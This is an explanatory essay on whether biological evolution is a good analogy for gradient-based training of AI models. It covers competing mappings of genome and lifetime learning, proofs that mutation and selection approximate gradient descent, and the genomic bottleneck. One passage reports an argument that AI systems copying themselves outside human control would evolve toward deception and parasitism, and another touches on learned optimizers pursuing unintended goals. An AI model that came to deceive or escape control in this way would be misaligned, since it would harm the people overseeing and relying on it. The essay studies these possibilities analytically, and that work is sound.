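# Evolution as an analogy for how gradient-based training shapes AI models

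## What corresponds to what when training is compared with evolution?

Natural selection and neural network training both build complicated systems through many small changes, and both produce structure that nobody planned. Evolution produced eyes, immune systems and human brains this way. Engineers train AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers improve. Because human intelligence evolved, people who think about the future of AI often use evolution to predict which features trained networks will have, whether those networks will pursue the goals their makers intended, and how abruptly their abilities might grow.

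Any argument from evolution to AI training assumes that certain parts of one correspond to certain parts of the other. Researchers disagree about which parts correspond, and most of all about what corresponds to the genome. Some say it is the numbers that training adjusts, some the code that engineers write, and some the partly trained model that the first stage of training produces. The same claim about genes can therefore imply quite different claims about AI, depending on who makes the comparison.

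### The parts of evolution

An organism inherits a genome, the set of instructions that biologists also call its genotype. Its body and behaviour make up its phenotype. Development leads from genotype to phenotype. A fertilised egg divides, cells specialise, nerves grow and connect, and the environment affects the outcome at every stage.

Natural selection changes a population when individuals differ, their offspring inherit those differences, and the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Random mutations in the genome keep supplying new variants. Selection acts on phenotypes, since a gazelle's body and behavior affect whether it escapes a cheetah, but the next generation inherits almost entirely genotype. Selection tends to raise genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. A worker bee with no offspring can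 still have high genetic fitness if she raises her sisters.

Chance can also change how common a genetic variant is, an effect biologists call genetic drift. For example, a storm may happen to kill most carriers of a harmless variant. In *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* (2026), a paper from a research workshop, Michael Desai describes evolution as an exploration of an enormous space of genotypes and phenotypes through mutation, drift and selection. He raises the possibility of precise connections between this exploration and the training of large machine-learning models.

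Many animals also learn during their lives. A child who grows up in Budapest learns Hungarian, which physically changes her brain, but her children will not be born speaking it. Evolution thus involves an outer loop, in which selection changes genomes over generations, and an inner loop, in which experience changes a single brain through learning mechanisms that the outer loop shaped.

### The parts of training

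A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the steps, and usually start with random weights, so the output is useless at first.

Training improves the weights by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Suppose that a language model reads "thank" and gives a probability of 0.2 to the next word being "you". With the usual loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct word, the loss on this example is about 1.61. If a change in the weights raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. The gradient, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss L would change with each of the weights. Gradient descent uses that list to move all of them at once:

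new weights = old weights − η∇L

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the data, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Most of a language model's training happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows, where the model writes whole answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from checking whether the answer is correct, or from a second model trained to imitate human judgements.

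After training, a model can still adapt to the text in its prompt without any change in its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt defines three invented words, the model will use them properly in the next sentence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pretraining text, whereas each token in the prompt takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not how much the model learns from a token. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of a book read last year, and text in the prompt to working memory.

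### Three ways to match the parts

The best-known mapping compares training to evolution and the trained model to an organism. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for it that are still in use. A base optimizer is a process, such as gradient descent or evolution, that searches for a good system. Sometimes the system it finds runs its own search, weighing possible plans or outputs against an internal criterion. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimizer. Most organisms are not mesa-optimizers. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics that selection favoured in its ancestors. An ordinary image classifier is not one either, because it sorts pictures without searching through anything. Human brains do plan, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, like building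 computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the same mapping, mainly to argue about whether trained systems will want what their training rewarded.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it allows that a proponent could rebuild the argument by likening evolution to a loss function. The comparison is clearer if we separate the quantity being optimized from the process that optimizes it. Genetic fitness then corresponds to the loss, with the sign reversed because selection raises fitness and training lowers loss, and natural selection corresponds to gradient descent. Both processes work without anyone having to hold the quantity as a goal. One difference is that programmers write the loss and can change it.

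Hubinger and colleagues do not name a counterpart for the genome, but the weights are the natural candidate because the search alters them and they persist from one conversation to the next. In-context learning then takes the place of lifetime learning. Patel made this comparison, arguing that gradient descent produces the ability to learn in context but the learning itself runs by some other process, much as evolution gave humans the ability to learn but is not how they learn. Karpathy was less sure that the processes differ. He recalled work in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line, asked it for the next value, and found in its weights something resembling a few steps of gradient descent.

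In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes compares training to a human lifetime of learning instead of to evolution. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) In his example of an AI that plays Pac-Man, the human genome corresponds to the repository of code for training and running the player, a lifetime of learning to the training, the adult to the trained player, and evolution to the engineers who wrote the code. He argues that people acquire nearly all their knowledge after conception, because the genome is far too small to hold it, and that a training script likewise contains a learning procedure and almost no knowledge. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also rejects the picture of training as an outer process that builds a much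 faster inner one, and holds that human learning is the closer parallel. That parallel is also open to question, because neuroscientists have not settled whether brains learn by anything like gradient descent.

Karpathy's mapping falls between these. He pointed out that a zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in much that the foal never has to learn. Engineers do not know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet, which also yields a starting point with much already built in. He therefore called pretraining "crappy evolution", a rough but practical substitute on which reinforcement learning can build. He was wary of taking the comparison further because animals came from a different optimisation process, and he prefers to think of language models as ghosts that mimic people.

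Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for gaining knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this but answered that pretraining does two separate things. It stores facts, and it forms circuits for general skills such as in-context learning. He wants to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core. His comparison therefore fits the general skills better than the facts, which make up much of what pretraining puts into a model.

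*Instrumental succession* (2026), a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, draws on biology and comes close to Karpathy's view. It likens pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents directly pass on what they acquired during their lives, because habits of speech that people learned become part of the model's structure from the start. It also calls pretraining a loose case of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a useful behaviour favours genetic variants that make the behaviour easier to learn, so that over generations it can become instinct. The Lamarckian comparison is better, although the "parents" are human writers and the "offspring" are networks. The Baldwin effect works through selection among genetic variants, and pretraining a single network involves no such selection.

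| Part of evolution | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Pretraining as evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who write and revise the code | Pretraining |
| Genome | The weights | Code, including architecture, learning rule and reward function | The pretrained weights |
| Lifetime learning | In-context learning | All training that changes the weights | Reinforcement learning and in-context learning |
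| Adult organism | The trained model | The trained model | The model after later training |
| Who proposed it | Hubinger and colleagues; Yudkowsky; Soares | Byrnes; Pope | Karpathy, in conversation with Patel |
| Why | Both are automatic searches that improve a score and may produce a system with aims of its own | In both, compact instructions start a learning process that supplies nearly all the knowledge | Both give later learning a starting point with much built in |

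### Where the genome goes when a model learns to be polite

A language model that answers courteously might have read millions of polite letters and many rude forum posts during pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the reward function might have given courteous answers higher scores. When a user opens a conversation by asking the model to address her as Doctor, it does so until the conversation ends.

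If training corresponds to evolution, the full set of weights corresponds to the genome, and politeness produced by training is inborn. Each update that made a polite reply more likely resembles a mutation that spread. A conversation corresponds to the model's lifetime, during which it learns only details of manners, such as the user's title.

If training is compared to a lifetime, the genome corresponds to the code. The code contains no polite phrases, but it includes a reward function that favours courtesy, much as a child may be born with a liking for approval but no knowledge of the word "please". On this view, the model learned its manners from experience. The reward function is part of the inheritance here, along with hunger and the dislike of pain, whereas in the comparison with evolution it belongs with the external conditions that decide which variants succeed.

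If only pretraining corresponds to evolution, the genome corresponds to the weights before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning corresponds to upbringing. On this reading, the model inherited the capacity for both courtesy and rudeness from the pretraining text, and reinforcement learning made courtesy its habit.

All three accounts describe the engineers doing the same thing, so no measurement of the model could show that one account is true and the others false. But an inference from one of them, such as "inborn traits are hard to change, so the model's politeness will be hard to change", can be right or wrong.

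All of these mappings are comparisons. A different claim, sometimes given the same name, is that AI systems may literally come to evolve, because they are copied with variations and some variants leave more copies than others. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that such systems may emerge soon and that selection would favour deception and parasitism once people lost control of the copying. Boudry, a commentator, thought the danger less near. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) grants that the self-copying seen so far is not yet a product of evolution, but still calls for regulation. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts one network and involves no reproduction, so the claim that AI systems may literally evolve could be true even if every analogy between evolution and training failed.

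### Byrnes's case against putting training in evolution's place

Byrnes argues against a specific forecast of how people will build AGI, which has three conditions. First, an automatic outer search finds an inner algorithm. Second, the search does the real design work, so the programmers cannot tell how the resulting algorithm operates by looking at it. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, with the search switched off. Evolution and the human brain satisfy all three, including the last, since a person can answer a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to satisfy at most two.

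Byrnes argues from the record of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not use an evolutionary search to design their aeroplane. Likewise, every well-known learning algorithm came from people who understood what they were writing. Byrnes's explanation is that automatic search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are hopelessly complicated. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to reflect the endless variety of how trucks look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few simple principles. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, is an awkward case, because it learns in a sense from its prompt, and gradient descent produced that ability without anyone designing it. He sets the case aside because he doubts that this sort of learning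 is enough for AGI.

His next argument concerns how the system comes to understand the world. In evolution, each brain starts with almost no knowledge and builds it up over a lifetime. If engineers copied this, each trial of a candidate algorithm might take weeks or more than a year, and no search could run enough trials to invent a new learning algorithm. They would instead inspect each result and fix things by hand. If they shortened the trials by carrying knowledge over from one version to the next, they would have to design the format of that knowledge themselves, and the search would only tune the details. If the system kept updating its weights while in use, it would resemble a person learning, and evolution would again be the wrong comparison.

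Gradient descent might still produce a model that already knows a lot when switched on and can also extend its knowledge indefinitely without further weight changes. Byrnes sees two obstacles. First, a model that already knows the contents of a textbook gains little from learning to read one, so training for knowledge weakens the pressure to learn. Second, engineers would in effect have to solve the central problem twice, once with a learning procedure they wrote and once with another that they do not understand. He does not rule the possibility out, and he calls this probably the weakest point in that part of his case. If such a model were produced, he writes, the evolution analogy might be fine after all.

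His last argument concerns speed. A search over network weights can find a way to sort a list, but it has to build the sorting out of matrix multiplications, which may run many orders of magnitude slower than a normal sorting program. An algorithm that people understand can use the computer's hardware directly. This argument is weaker for a language model that can write and run an ordinary program, because the model doesn't have to do the sorting in its own weights.

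Language models have since moved some way towards the possibility that Byrnes left open. In 2025 Patel described models that notice an error partway through a problem, say so and try another approach, all within the prompt. But in the same conversation Karpathy complained that one could not simply tell a model something and have it remember, so that part of the possibility was still missing. Even if Byrnes is right about how people will build AGI, that doesn't settle whether gradient descent leaves traces in a network like those that selection leaves in an organism.

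### When the comparison supports a conclusion

An analogy supports a conclusion only if the two cases share the features that produce the result. What the Wright brothers learned from birds about lift applied to aeroplanes because air flowing over a wing produces lift in both. Other features of birds, such as laying eggs, were irrelevant. A long list of resemblances between evolution and training is therefore of little use until someone identifies which of them cause the result in question.

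An existence proof requires less correspondence between evolution and training than a prediction does. If evolution, a search with no foresight, produced brains that plan, then searches of that general kind can produce planners. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. Showing that planning will probably arise in a language model also requires an account of why it arose in evolution and evidence that the same cause is at work in training.

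The same requirement determines which mapping to use, and the choice can change with the question. An argument about how a search moves through possible designs should compare gradient descent with selection, even if Byrnes's picture is useful for other purposes. An argument about how rewards shape what a creature comes to want should draw more on lifetime learning, where rewards act on the brain directly. If some feature of animals exists because their genomes are small, it is evidence about AI only if training forces its results through something comparably small.

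## Is gradient descent mathematically a kind of natural selection?

Gradient descent computes the downhill direction before each step. In evolution, mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and selection then keeps some and removes others. Under certain conditions, many rounds of mutation and selection nonetheless approximate gradient descent on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a very simple kind of evolution, in which a single network mutates repeatedly and a rule determines whether to keep each mutation. Their proof doesn't imply that gradient descent itself involves any selection.

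### How blind mutations can follow a gradient

Take a network with loss L. To every weight, add a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mutation size. Compute the loss again and call the change ΔL. Then keep the mutation with probability

min(1, e^(−βΔL))

and otherwise go back to the old weights. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule and use it to simulate particles. Mutations that lower the loss always stay. Mutations that raise it sometimes stay, and the number β sets how strict the rule is. If a mutation raises the loss by 0.1, it survives about 90% of the time when β is 1, but only about once in 22,000 times when β is 100.

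To see why this follows the gradient, suppose that mutations are so small that the loss near the network is practically a straight slope. Write εᵢ for the change to weight i. Then ΔL is roughly ε·∇L, which means each weight's change times the slope of the loss in that weight, all added up. Every mutation ε has an exact opposite, −ε, which is equally likely and changes the loss by the same amount in the other direction. If the rule kept everything, these pairs would cancel and the network would on average go nowhere. But the rule rejects some of the uphill mutations, a fraction of about βΔL when βΔL is small, and so their downhill partners go partly uncancelled. The average change in weight i is therefore

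−β × average of [εᵢ (ε·∇L), counting uphill mutations only]

The product εᵢ(ε·∇L) is the same for ε and −ε, so the uphill half contributes exactly half of the full average. Mutations to different weights are independent, which leaves only the εᵢ² term, and its average is σ². The result is

average change in weights ≈ −(βσ²/2)∇L

This is gradient descent with step size η = βσ²/2. Individual steps scatter around the average with a variance of about σ² in each weight, so a single run is gradient descent with a lot of noise.

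A stricter version makes β infinite and keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss. The approximation above no longer works, because βΔL is no longer small, but a geometric argument does. Split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles doesn't affect the loss, so the rule ignores it and it averages to zero. The part along the gradient follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the rule deletes the uphill half. If we count each rejected mutation as a step of length zero, the average downhill movement is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ:

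average change in weights ≈ −(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

Here |∇L| is the length of the gradient. Dividing by it makes the average step equally long on steep and gentle slopes, and Whitelam and colleagues identify this with a known variant, clipped gradient descent. The variance of the noise falls to σ²/2 per weight because half the steps are now zero.

Both formulas are exact only as the mutation size approaches zero. They also require that the same weights always give the same loss. The network's architecture doesn't matter, and the proof doesn't require a population.

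### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(a² + 4b²). It starts at a = b = 1, where the loss is 2.5. The gradient there is (1, 4), so the loss is four times as sensitive to b as to a. The mutation size is 0.01, and the rule keeps only mutations that lower the loss.

Suppose the first mutation adds 0.006 to a and subtracts 0.008 from b. The loss falls to about 2.474, so the mutation is kept, even though the change in a was harmful. The second mutation, tried from the same starting point as the first, subtracts 0.012 from a and adds 0.005 to b. The loss rises to about 2.508, so the helpful change in a is rejected along with the harmful change in b. Selection keeps or rejects each mutation as a whole, so the separate slopes for a and b emerge only over many trials.

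The average step has length 0.01/√(2π), or about 0.0040. The gradient's length is √17, about 4.12, so the average step is

−0.0040 × (1, 4)/4.12 ≈ (−0.00097, −0.00387)

It points exactly downhill, with four times as much movement in b as in a. It lowers the loss by about 0.016.

The same example shows how small the mutations must be. A typical mutation changes the loss by about 0.041 because of the slope, and curvature adds only about 0.00025 on average, which is negligible. With a mutation size of 1, these figures are about 4.1 and 2.5. The surface is then no longer close to linear over the length of a mutation, so the derivation fails.

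### The cost of having many weights

In the example, the average downhill movement of 0.0040 is about 40% of the typical step length. This proportion shrinks as networks grow, because each extra weight adds another direction in which the mutation moves at random.

With N weights, each contributing a variance of σ²/2, the typical (root-mean-square) length of a step is σ√(N/2). The useful part is still σ/√(2π). Dividing one by the other gives

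1/√(πN) ≈ 0.56/√N

For a billion weights this is about 1 part in 56,000. Leaving out the rejected mutations raises it only to 0.80/√N, or about 1 part in 40,000.

Repetition helps because the useful parts of the steps add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random parts add up only in proportion to its square root. But on a constant slope, the useful movement would take about πN steps to match the random movement, or about three billion steps for a network of a billion weights. Gradient descent finds the whole direction in one calculation, which takes a few times as much computation as the loss.

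The ratio overstates the difficulty of evolving a large network, since much of the random movement may be in directions that hardly affect the loss. Researchers have fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using evolution strategies, which average many random changes before each move. Still, the ratio shows that two methods can be proven equivalent on average and yet differ enormously in efficiency.

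### How inherited variation bends the path

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts this mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because both the acceptance rule and the "temperature" that β represents come from physics. In real populations, many variants exist at once and leave different numbers of offspring, and there is no Metropolis rule.

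Biologists have their own gradient equation for that situation. Russell Lande introduced it in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the population's average traits, Δz̄ is their change over one generation, and W̄ is average fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ln W̄, lists how fast the logarithm of average fitness would rise as each average trait increases. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the heritable variance of each trait, and the other entries hold covariances, which measure how much inherited differences in two traits vary together.

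Suppose leg length and ear length in a population of hares each have a heritable variance of 1 cm², with a covariance of 0.5 cm². Selection favours longer legs with a gradient of 0.2 per centimetre, and ear length has no effect on fitness. In one generation legs lengthen by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 cm, and ears still lengthen by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 cm. If selection also mildly favours shorter ears, with a gradient of −0.1, the two effects on ears cancel and legs lengthen by only 0.15 cm. A population with no heritable variation cannot respond to selection, however strong it is.

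In plain gradient descent, the table that multiplies the gradient has the step size η in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this to place training methods and selection in one family whose members differ mainly in that table. The Metropolis procedure also fits. If each weight has its own mutation size σᵢ, its step size is βσᵢ²/2, so weights with larger mutations change more for the same gradient.

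Unequal variation can bend a population's path away from the direction of steepest descent and towards the minimum. In the example with two weights, gradient descent sets off mostly along b, in the direction (−1, −4). A population with four times as much heritable variance in a as in b would set off in the direction (−1, −1), straight towards the minimum at zero. Engineers get the same effect with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to rescale each step. Nothing in evolution sets these variances for this purpose. As Frank points out, strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours. The response then slows until mutation or some other process restores the variation.

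### The Price equation

Lande's equation follows from a more general statement by George Price. In words, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average difference between offspring and their parents, with parents counted in proportion to their fitness. In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is an individual's trait, w is its fitness relative to an average of 1, and E means the average over the population.

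Half the birds in a hypothetical population have 10 mm beaks and half have 12 mm beaks. The long-beaked birds leave three times as many offspring, so the two groups' relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance term is 0.5, so if every chick's beak is the same length as its parent's, the average rises from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. If every chick's beak is 0.2 mm shorter than its parent's, the last term is −0.2 and the average rises by only 0.3 mm.

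To get from here to a gradient, fit a straight line to fitness plotted against the trait. The covariance term equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. With several traits, it becomes the covariance table times a list of slopes, which is the form of Lande's equation. When all the variants lie very close together, the fitted slopes become the gradient at a point. Frank then treats a single network as the limiting case of a population and arrives at a general formula:

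Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for traits or weights, f for the slope of performance, M for the table that rescales it, b for changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ for noise. In Adam, an optimizer that engineers often use to train language models, b is momentum: part of each step continues the direction of earlier steps.

The Price equation is an identity, a way of dividing up any change in an average, and Frank says his law is not an empirical hypothesis. So the fact that selection and gradient descent both fit the formula is not evidence that they build similar things. Grimmer similarly criticizes the law as "taxonomic rather than generative", since it can label the parts of an optimizer but cannot explain what evolutionary process would produce that optimizer.

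Grimmer tries to supply such a process. He starts from an asexual population with continuous traits and shows that the average of a small, closely clustered group within it moves by a form of stochastic gradient ascent. To represent the whole population accurately, the group must also drift at random, with a variance equal to what mutation adds in a generation minus any growth in the group's own variance. Adding this noise to SGD makes it a valid simulation of evolution. Ordinary SGD doesn't qualify because its noise comes from sampling the data and depends on how much the gradients differ between sampled examples. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

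### Where the match fails

These results rest on conditions that living populations often break, and some of the exceptions are important in evolution.

Mutations can be large. Duplicating a whole gene, for example, can take a lineage past poor designs that a series of small improvements could never get beyond. Whitelam and colleagues find that as mutations get larger, the procedure stops following the gradient but can still learn, and that beyond some size it no longer learns in any reasonable time.

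The strict acceptance rule never loses an improvement, whereas genetic drift can remove a beneficial mutation from a finite population or spread a harmful one. The biologists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright disagreed for decades about how much drift matters. Fisher thought large populations steadily gain fitness through selection, while Wright thought small groups need drift to cross fitness plateaus and valleys. Grimmer argues that, without sexual reproduction, the two accounts describe the same process at different scales. He illustrates this with a maze where fitness is constant along the corridors and zero in the walls. Any single lineage that escapes has wandered out by drift, but the population as a whole spreads through the corridors until some members reach the exit. Exact gradient descent starting in a corridor would not move, because the gradient there is zero.

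Sexual reproduction breaks the match in a different way. Recombination mixes the genes of two parents, so it can split up genes that work well only together. It can also combine in one descendant two improvements that arose in different families. In an asexual population those families compete, and one improvement may be lost when its family dies out. A gradient step can combine separate improvements because it adjusts every weight at once. In this respect it resembles a sexual population more than the asexual ones in these proofs.

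A population can also split. Let the loss be (a² − 1)², which has minima at a = 1 and a = −1 and a peak between them at a = 0. If a population starts at the peak, selection drives part of it down each side. Once both parts have reached the minima, the population's mean is still a = 0, where the loss is 1, although every individual has a loss near 0.

In all of the derivations above, fitness depends on the individual and its surroundings, not on what the rest of the population is doing. Sex ratios are a standard counterexample. When males are rare, parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, which makes males more common and removes the advantage. The fitness of a trait therefore changes as the population changes. Predators and prey also keep changing each other's fitness. A network that learns from a fixed set of examples has a fixed loss surface, but when a program learns chess by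 playing against itself, its opponent improves along with it.

At high mutation rates, selection can favour robustness over peak performance. If one type of organism leaves ten offspring, of which seven die of new mutations, and another leaves six, of which only one dies, the second type will take over despite its lower fertility, because it has five survivors to the first type's three. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the winner occupies a broad, flat region of the fitness landscape where small changes do little harm. Exact gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, not the loss at nearby points. The contrast is less clear for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Grimmer describes 2023 work by Kucharavy and colleagues that derives SGD as a limit of a population-genetic model and likens survival of the flattest to flat minima, regions where small changes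 in a network's weights barely raise the loss.

### Does SGD count as cumulative selection?

Training and evolution could both fall under a category broader than natural selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes one that requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Drift alone does not qualify, because neutral variants all have the same chance of persisting.

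The category is meant to explain how random variation can build something complicated in a reasonable time. Someone making one guess per second at a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase by spinning all the wheels each time, but only around ten minutes by leaving each correct letter in place. The second method uses only one lock, so it involves no population.

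Arthur argues that SGD meets all three conditions. Random samples of data make the weights vary. The weights change quickly far from the optimum, where the gradient is large, and slowly near it, so better states last longer. A small step size keeps each state close to the one before.

He then considers the objection that this variation is not really random, because the gradient directs it. He replies that admitting directed variation does little harm, since selective breeding is directed too and still meets the usual conditions for evolution by selection, though nobody calls it natural. The reply is not entirely convincing, because a dog breeder chooses which puppies will have offspring but doesn't choose the mutations, while gradient descent calculates the change itself and makes it without trying any alternatives. The claim that better states last longer also has a problem, because a state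 lasts under gradient descent when the slope is small, whether or not its loss is low. On the surface (a² − 1)², for example, a network exactly at a = 0 has zero gradient and stays there, although its loss is high.

Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, and the category works well enough for that. SGD and evolution both retain earlier progress and build on it, so neither has to find a complicated design in one lucky guess. This similarity helps explain how complexity accumulates, but not which complex design results.

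### What equality on average implies about the solution

Whitelam and colleagues conclude from their proof that, where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore perform equally well on new data. Their simulations support this for averages over many runs. When they trained a network of 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine wave, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In a noisier test, with β at 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

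Evolution doesn't average separate histories, and an engineer uses one trained network at a time. The equality holds exactly for the next small step from a given position. Over many steps, separate runs drift apart and encounter different slopes. The average of those slopes equals the slope at the average position if the runs stay close together or the surface is a bowl like ½(a² + 4b²). On a surface with several valleys, the two generally differ, and the average network may lie on a ridge where no run would settle.

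The noise can also determine where a run ends up. Plain gradient descent with small steps usually settles in a valley near its starting point. The Metropolis procedure with a finite β never settles completely. Given enough time, it visits every region and spends time at each setting of the weights in proportion to e^(−βL), so it spends more time in the wider of two equally deep valleys. With infinite β, it cannot climb out of a valley by small steps and may not reach the lowest one.

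Networks trained by gradient descent and by mutation and selection can reach the same loss on the training data with quite different weights. In directions that don't affect the loss, gradient descent leaves the weights where they started, while mutation keeps moving them at random. These random movements cancel out when averaged over many runs. To find out whether the networks also work differently, researchers therefore have to train networks by both methods and compare them individually.

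## How can a small genome specify a large brain?

In the derivations so far, each mutation changed a network's weights directly. Animals, however, inherit DNA rather than the strengths of their synapses (the connections between nerve cells), and a mammal's DNA is far too short to list every synapse. Selection can therefore shape a mammal's inborn wiring only by changing the DNA from which the embryo builds it.

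Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". It matters because animals can do many things before they have had time to learn them. Karpathy's zebra foal is one example, and a young spider, which can hunt at once, is another. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that selection favours abilities present from birth. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up, more of the first species will survive the month. Learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for the genome to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

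The genome must therefore contribute a good deal of useful wiring, and the question is how it fits.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. DNA has four letters, so each letter can carry two bits. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million letters, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. Its wiring can be written as a table with a row and a column for every neuron, with a 1 where the row's neuron connects to the column's and a 0 where it does not. The table has 302² = 91,204 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. As Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, the worm's genome has more than enough room for this table; it could hold about 2,000 copies. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, which is what we would expect if their genes specified it closely, though this doesn't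 prove that the DNA contains anything like a list of connections.

The human genome, by contrast, is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so listing where every synapse leads takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, since its roughly 3 × 10⁹ letters, at two bits each, give 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

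| What the estimate compares | Genome (bits) | Wiring (bits) | Wiring divided by genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, yes-or-no table | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | about 1/2,000 |
| Human brain, using Zador's figures | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 |
| Human cortex, using the figures of Shuvaev and colleagues | about 10⁹ | at least 10¹⁵ | about 1,000,000 |
| Human brain, counting 7% of the genome | 4 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 9,000,000 |

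Published ratios differ because they are based on different counts. Zador puts the gap at a factor of at least a million, which his figures reach if each neuron has about 1,600 synapses instead of 1,000. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons, and round the genome down to 10⁹ bits.

The last row of the table allows for DNA whose sequence may not matter to the organism. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a naive estimate that at least 7% of the human genome, about 49 megabytes, carries information relevant to reproduction. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik also think the genome probably contains far less than its maximum of 6 × 10⁹ bits, since much of the sequence is partly random. The useful part also has to specify the liver and the immune system, not just the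 brain.

Using five extra bits to record the strength of each synapse would raise Zador's total by only 14%, because most of the bits specify where connections go. The format of the wiring description matters much more. A full yes-or-no table like the worm's, but for 10¹¹ neurons, would take 10²² bits, nearly all of them zeros.

These human figures measure how much information it would take to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, not how much a newborn's brain needs in order to work. Identical twins have the same genome but different synapses, and both learn to walk, so much of the detail can vary without harm. The genome is too small to list every synapse under any plausible assumptions, but how short a sufficient description could be remains an open question.

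### Rules in place of lists

A genome can save space by encoding the brain indirectly, through rules that generate many connections at once. A simple example is a rule that connects every neuron in a grid to its four nearest neighbours.

A million neurons arranged in a square, 1,000 by 1,000, have 10¹² possible connections. A full table with one bit for each would fill 125 gigabytes. If each neuron has only four targets, a list of the actual connections takes about 8 × 10⁷ bits, or 10 megabytes, because naming one neuron in a million takes 20 bits.

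The rule is even shorter. Every neuron away from the edge has eight neighbors, and the rule uses 8 bits to record which of them it connects to, with "yes" for up, down, left and right and "no" for the diagonals. The height and width of the square take another 10 bits each, for a total of 28. For a square of a billion neurons, the full table takes 10¹⁸ bits and the rule takes 38.

Something also has to carry out the rule. On a computer, this is a short program that goes through the neurons one at a time. In an embryo, it is cells that already touch their neighbours and can grow connections to them. Specifying this machinery also takes information, but the same machinery can carry out any of the 256 rules that 8 bits can express.

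The saving reduces flexibility, because those 256 patterns are a tiny fraction of the possible wiring diagrams. To add one irregular connection, the genome must specify both of its ends, which takes 40 bits, more than the whole rule takes.

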